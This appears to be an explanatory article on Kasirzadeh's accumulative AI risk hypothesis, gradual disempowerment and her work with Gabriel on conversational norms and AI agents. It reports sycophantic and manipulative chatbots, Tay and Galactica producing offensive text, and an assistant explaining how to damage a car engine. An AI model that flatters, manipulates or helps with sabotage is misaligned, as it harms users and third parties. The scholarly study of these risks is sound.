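Others had suggested before Kasirzadeh that an existential catastrophe could be slow. In 2002 Bostrom described what he called a "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values over a relatively long time. In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote about current and near-term AI as a potential existential risk factor, and Kasirzadeh cites them among scholars who don't necessarily take the decisive view. Her contribution was to contrast the two pathways explicitly and to use systems analysis to explain how ordinary social harms might combine.

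In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues cite her hypothesis among related work and describe a catastrophe that requires no collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of America's economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so companies have to attract people as employees and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

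If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, competition would push companies and states to use them. People would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence. Attempts to fix one part of the problem could worsen another. For instance, a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but can't direct the economy or government, and in the extreme one they struggle to obtain food or land. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as existential even if the economy is booming.

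This would be hard for Kasirzadeh's monitoring network to detect, because power grids, banks and hospitals might pass every stress test while no longer serving human purposes. Kulveit and colleagues propose different measurements, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make.

They also explain permanence better. Past oppressive systems relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state with automated police and soldiers could predict and suppress unrest, so revolt might no longer work. This explanation needs a stronger assumption about technology, because AI would have to replace people almost everywhere, including in the security forces. Jedlička's objection is still relevant to the years before that happened, when workers could strike and soldiers could disobey.

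### Later meanings of "accumulative"

Other authors have adopted Kasirzadeh's term "accumulative" to describe quite different processes. Grey and Segerie use it for gradual disempowerment, which they divide into the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the lock-in of current values, and human dependence on AI for thinking. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply it to effects that develop with repeated use of AI systems. They cite Kasirzadeh but present accumulative risk as a neglected alternative to existential risk, whereas she coined the term for a type of existential risk.

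| Source | What accumulates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Damage to society's resilience | A trigger causes unrecoverable collapse |
| Grey and Segerie | Loss of human knowledge, power and independence | People gradually lose control |
| Li and colleagues | Effects of repeated AI use on people and institutions | Harm that need not be existential |

Li and colleagues worry that safety tests usually judge one answer at a time. A chatbot might reassure a user after every quarrel, and each reply might be acceptable, but over several months the user might become less willing to consider other people's views. They compare this to a social media feed in which every post is permissible but the selection is persistently narrow. They recommend tracking users over time, but caution that long or repeated use is not harmful in itself.

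This version of the idea is much easier to test than Kasirzadeh's, and there is already some evidence. Li and colleagues report a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that three weeks of repeated interaction with sycophantic (unduly agreeable) AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. But in a four-week randomised study, Fang and colleagues found that the type of chatbot and conversation they assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on average, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy.

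Even the positive result concerns a single harm that grows over time, but Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires different harms to make one another worse. Li and colleagues suggest how this could happen to one person. Flattery keeps a user talking, the user reveals more private information, and the system then uses that information to manipulate them. They say that existing studies do not establish the complete loop. On a larger scale, *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, lists cascading failures and weakened resilience among the possible consequences of widespread AI use. Its example is a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics. This is a judgement about what could happen, and it does not measure whether harms compound. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the damage from two harms occurring together with the damage each does alone.

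## What did Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose for aligning language models with human values?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think developers should remove harms one at a time, but also work out what makes a conversation good and design chatbots to meet that standard. They take the standard from philosophy and linguistics, and argue that it varies with the purpose of the conversation. A chatbot that helps a chemist should follow different norms from one that moderates a political debate or helps someone write a novel.

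Even harm reduction, the approach behind the taxonomy they helped write, requires such a standard. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop saying false things must first decide what counts as true, and the answer differs between a weather report and a fairy tale. Bias is similarly difficult because researchers define it in several competing ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore add a "principle-based" approach, which starts from the norms that make communication succeed.

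### Why grammar and literal meaning are not enough

A sentence can fail at three levels: syntax (grammar), semantics (literal meaning) and pragmatics (how context and shared assumptions shape what an utterance means). Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no literal sense.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the third level with a user who feels bad about the political situation in the Middle East and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot suggests doing "whatever makes you feel better". The grammar is correct and the words make sense, but taken literally the advice covers bullying colleagues and trolling strangers online. Most people would rule these out and assume that it means something like talking to a friend, because they rely on what philosophers call the common ground, the information that both parties take for granted.

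### Five kinds of utterance

People also use sentences to do different things, so no single test of truth works for every sentence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify these uses with a scheme from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle.

| Kind | Example | How to judge it | Advice for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | "It's raining" | Does it match the facts? | No general restriction |
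| Directive | "Seek out therapy immediately" | Would the action achieve its goal, and does the listener have reason to want that goal? | No general restriction |
| Expressive | "I'm so angry right now" | Does the speaker have that feeling? | Be wary, because a chatbot may have no feelings to express |
| Performative | A head of state declares war | Do the words bring about the change? | Avoid in most contexts, because a chatbot lacks the authority |
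| Commissive | A promise to help if your bicycle breaks down | Does the speaker keep the commitment? | Avoid if the system can't remember or carry out the promise |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow exceptions. A therapy chatbot might say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient, who understands what kind of system it is. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) give a reason to keep such exceptions narrow: chatbots, they argue, can offer only rote apologies, which can't do some of the main things sincere ones do. Rote sympathy may still comfort a patient, but a customer who gets an apology for a mistake usually wants someone to take responsibility for it.

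The advice on promises depends on what the system can do. An assistant that can set an alarm can keep a promise to wake someone up, so the restriction applies to fewer systems as developers add memory and tools.

Even the first row is open to dispute. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions, but find the objections to it weighty. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma in which either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can avoid part of this dispute because they prefer to read their claims without attributing minds to machines. A false statement about the weather, for example, is false whatever produced it. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also hold that chatbots are not morally responsible for what they say, and don't settle who is.

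### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which each person contributes what its purpose requires at that point. He set out four maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and not much more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, and avoid ambiguity and needless length.

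Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think chatbots should learn these maxims, but the maxims alone don't determine what a chatbot should say. A sufficient explanation of vaccines might take two sentences for a child and twenty pages for a medical student. They expect the requirements of the maxim of quality to vary especially strongly with context.

One of their examples shows how much even a factual claim depends on context. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) describe a scientific chatbot reporting that Proxima Centauri is the closest star to Earth in *In conversation with AI*, a summary for DeepMind's website. They write that the chatbot should report this only after checking the facts. Strictly speaking, the claim is false, because the Sun is closer. Astronomers would understand that the speaker was leaving out the Sun, but a child might not.

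Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, rejects the premise that a chatbot can be a cooperative speaker. Speakers in a cooperative conversation care about getting things right for each other, which is a form of respect, and anyone who shows it is owed respect in return. Almotahari argues that people don't owe language models this respect, so the models can't be cooperative speakers. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, raises the related problem that theories of conversation rely heavily on intentions and beliefs, which we have no good reason to think chatbots have.

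These objections weaken Grice's explanation of conversation more than they weaken the use of his maxims as design standards. A developer can require relevant answers without supposing that the model cares about the user. But if a chatbot has no beliefs, it can't break the maxim of quality's rule against saying what it believes to be false, and only that maxim's requirement for evidence remains.

### Ideals for science, democracy and fiction

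Kasirzadeh and Gabriel fill the gap that the maxims leave with *discursive ideals*, the norms of good speech specific to a domain. They derive these norms from what people in the domain are trying to achieve.

**Science.** Scientists try to explain, predict and control the world. Their ideals include accuracy, simplicity and consistency with other knowledge, and these can conflict. For example, a complicated curve may fit a set of data better than a straight line but be harder to understand. Scientists also make value judgements. If regulators require a lot of evidence before calling a chemical toxic, they will rarely mislabel a safe one, which benefits producers, but they will approve harmful ones more often. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want a scientific chatbot to be able to state such judgements when needed.

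Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use Galactica as a cautionary example. Meta trained this model on 48 million scientific articles, textbooks and other texts to help researchers and students. It withdrew the public demo three days after launching it in November 2022, because the model responded to some prompts with incorrect, racist or sexist text.

In **democratic debate**, the aim is to let people who disagree cooperate. The central ideal is civility, which the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun describes as communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed badly at this in 2016, when the company let it talk freely with Twitter users and had to withdraw it within 24 hours because of its obscene and inflammatory messages.

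Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want chatbots to follow conventions that actually express respect, rather than copy whatever a society considers polite, since a racist or caste-based society may demand humiliating displays of deference. They also argue that chatbots have no right to free speech, so a company that restricts what a chatbot says does not wrong it.

In **creative writing**, the aims are originality, self-expression and beauty. Factual accuracy matters little, and a chatbot may voice feelings or make promises as part of a role. The difficult case is AI Dungeon, an adventure game in which a language model writes the story in response to players. Some players' prompts led the model to write about sexual encounters involving children.

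The ideals explain some of these cases better than others. Tay plainly lacked civility, and Galactica's errors violated the ideals of science. But the AI Dungeon stories would be objectionable in any domain, however original or well written, so a developer needs the harm-reduction approach to rule them out.

### One question in three domains

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a different example for each domain, but a single request makes the contrast easier to see. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a town should ban cars from its centre. The user might be a transport researcher, a resident on a public forum that the chatbot moderates, or a novelist writing a comic chapter.

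| Maxim | Researcher | Resident on the forum | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The measured effects of similar bans, with the uncertainty | A short account of each main position | Enough detail to set the scene |
| Quality | Evidence for every claim | A fair report of what residents think and why | A consistent plot, which need not be true |
| Relation | Traffic, pollution and trade | Also personal needs, such as a disabled resident's access to shops | The mayor's feud with a parking attendant |
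| Manner | Precise technical terms | Plain, respectful language | Jokes and deliberate ambiguity |

All three answers follow Grice's maxims, but each would be a poor answer in the other two settings. The researcher doesn't need the feud in the novelist's answer, and the novelist has little use for the researcher's margins of error. On the forum, the chatbot should help residents discuss the choice without making it for them, because the evidence can't determine how they should weigh cleaner air against easier access.

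### Practical proposals and admitted limits

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that developers use different methods to evaluate different kinds of utterance and recruit a varied group of people to label training data so that the labels capture implied meanings. They also want public discussion of what the ideals should be.

Their most unusual proposal is "context construction and elucidation", in which a chatbot helps the user understand what kind of conversation they are having. On the residents' forum, it might explain that the aim is to find an arrangement people can live with. It might also ask an angry participant for reasons. The user wouldn't need to know the norms of debate in advance. This could improve discussions, but it also gives the chatbot influence over them. If it described the car ban as a purely technical matter, residents might stop mentioning needs that nobody had measured.

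Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their account of each domain "impressionistic" and say that others must work out the details. They focus on written English and on one tradition in the philosophy of language, and leave open whether other languages and cultures would produce different ideals. This is a serious gap because companies sell language models worldwide.

### Who decides what a conversation is for?

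The proposal depends on identifying the domain correctly. The maker of a storytelling game can set the domain in advance, but a general-purpose chatbot receives requests of every kind. If users choose the domain, they can escape the norms of truthfulness by labelling disinformation as fiction, a danger that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge. A company that chooses the domain can treat a contested political question as a scientific one.

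Many conversations also belong to two domains. Political satire is both creative and democratic, and it often works by being uncivil. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect such overlaps and say that people should decide how much weight each ideal gets in an open and legitimate way, but they give no procedure for doing so and don't rank the ideals. If a resident on the forum posts a false pollution figure, their framework shows that accuracy competes with consideration for the speaker, but not how bluntly the chatbot should correct the mistake.

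In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) build on the proposal with 11 requirements for handling context. They suggest that chatbots negotiate the context with users. For example, a chatbot could point out that a request for a formal but casual email is contradictory and ask which tone matters more. The user could ask what the chatbot thinks the goal is. Sterken and Kirkpatrick would even let a model propose exceptions to its usual norms, though they expect AI safety experts to object.

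They also note that a chatbot that forgets too much can't follow a conversation, while one that retains too much may mix up separate conversations, for example by bringing a user's interest in philosophy into holiday planning. They argue that companies make this worse by training each model to have one fixed personality, whereas a professor can joke at dinner and be formal in a lecture. They overstate how fixed the personality is, since chatbots readily change tone on request, and they support their case with examples rather than measurements. Asking the user is still a sensible way to resolve honest ambiguity, but it won't stop a user who lies about the purpose, so some limits have to apply in every domain.

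Researchers can at least test how models handle conflicts between values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with conflicting values opposite each other. This yields 12 conflicts, such as power against universalism. Like the CIVICS prompts, such a test can show which value a model favours, but not which one it should favour.

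### Two additional maxims

Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, argue that Grice's four maxims need two additions for conversations with AI. *Benevolence* requires a speaker to avoid rudeness and harm, and to refuse harmful requests. *Transparency* requires a speaker to be open about what it doesn't know, what it can't do and what it won't discuss. They explain that training can discourage this openness. When Google trained its LaMDA model, human raters often marked it down for answering "I don't know" to a question about its favourite island, although the answer was accurate.

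The maxim of benevolence that Miehling and colleagues add fills the gap shown by AI Dungeon, because it applies whether or not the domain is political. But a strict ban on rudeness would make it hard to write a convincing villain. Miehling and colleagues accept that some maxims matter less in some contexts, so their additions reduce the need for discursive ideals but don't remove it.

They also tested whether models understand the maxims. They split the six maxims into 13 requirements and left out honesty, because it is hard to measure. Two versions of Llama 3 and one of Mixtral, all openly available, then judged replies in 1,000 conversations against the remaining 12. The researchers labelled 50 of the conversations by hand to check the models' accuracy.

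The models confused the requirements with one another. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to damage a car engine, and the assistant answered. The answer was harmful but on topic, yet the larger Llama model marked it as off topic. Its stated reason was that the assistant shouldn't help anyone damage an engine. Miehling and colleagues attribute such mistakes to training that heavily emphasizes harmlessness. The accuracy figures are rough because they come from only 50 hand-labelled conversations, and all three models are now old. The example still shows that when one model grades another, a strong objection on one point can distort the grades on the rest.

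### Later tests of the maxims

Later researchers have tested language models on the maxims. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) adapts a test designed for children, with short dialogues in which one answer follows a maxim and another breaks it, and compares the probabilities that small language models assign to the two answers. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) examines models that work together and finds failures in both speaking and listening, though a listening model can sometimes recover when its partner breaks a maxim. The paper makes no specific claims about conversations with people.

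*Not What, But How* (2026) describes an audit in which a judge decides whether each reply satisfies each maxim. For quality, the judge considers whether the reply appears genuine and reliable, without checking the facts. A confident falsehood could therefore pass, which is almost the reverse of what Grice intended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also found quality to be the maxim most dependent on context, so it is the one for which judging by appearance is most likely to mislead. A high score on all four maxims would not show that a model can tell a request for science from a request for satire.

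### From conversation to action

A chatbot that gives bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas an AI agent can act by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe such systems along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is how far the system can act without outside direction. They adapt the levels from those for self-driving cars.
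- **Efficacy** is how much it can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is.
- **Goal complexity** is how well it can break a goal into parts, put them in order and balance them.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks it can do.

Together the four scores make an "agentic profile". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems, all of them old by now.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
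|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A single ranking would hide these differences. The Waymo car has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 and can do more physical damage, but it handles fewer kinds of task. Each dimension also calls for a different safeguard. Greater autonomy requires closer monitoring and a way to intervene, and greater efficacy requires stricter safety measures. A general system may need rules that cover several industries because it can carry risks from one to another, and they cite Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk for this point.

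Goal complexity affects alignment most directly. People can check a summary by comparing it with a human-written one, but they can't easily check a long plan that trades off several values. They may need other AI systems to help evaluate the plan, or methods for examining the model's internal reasoning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also reject full autonomy as a goal unless the system is reliably aligned, has limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a contained environment.

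The efficacy scale covers simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the system affects the world only through people. An agent that trades shares online fits none of these categories, since the market is real, the agent handles no physical objects and no person carries out its trades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention such an agent as an example of high impact. They present the scale as a first attempt that needs refinement. They also recommend reassessing agents regularly, because a developer can change an agent's profile by giving the same model a new tool or a longer memory.
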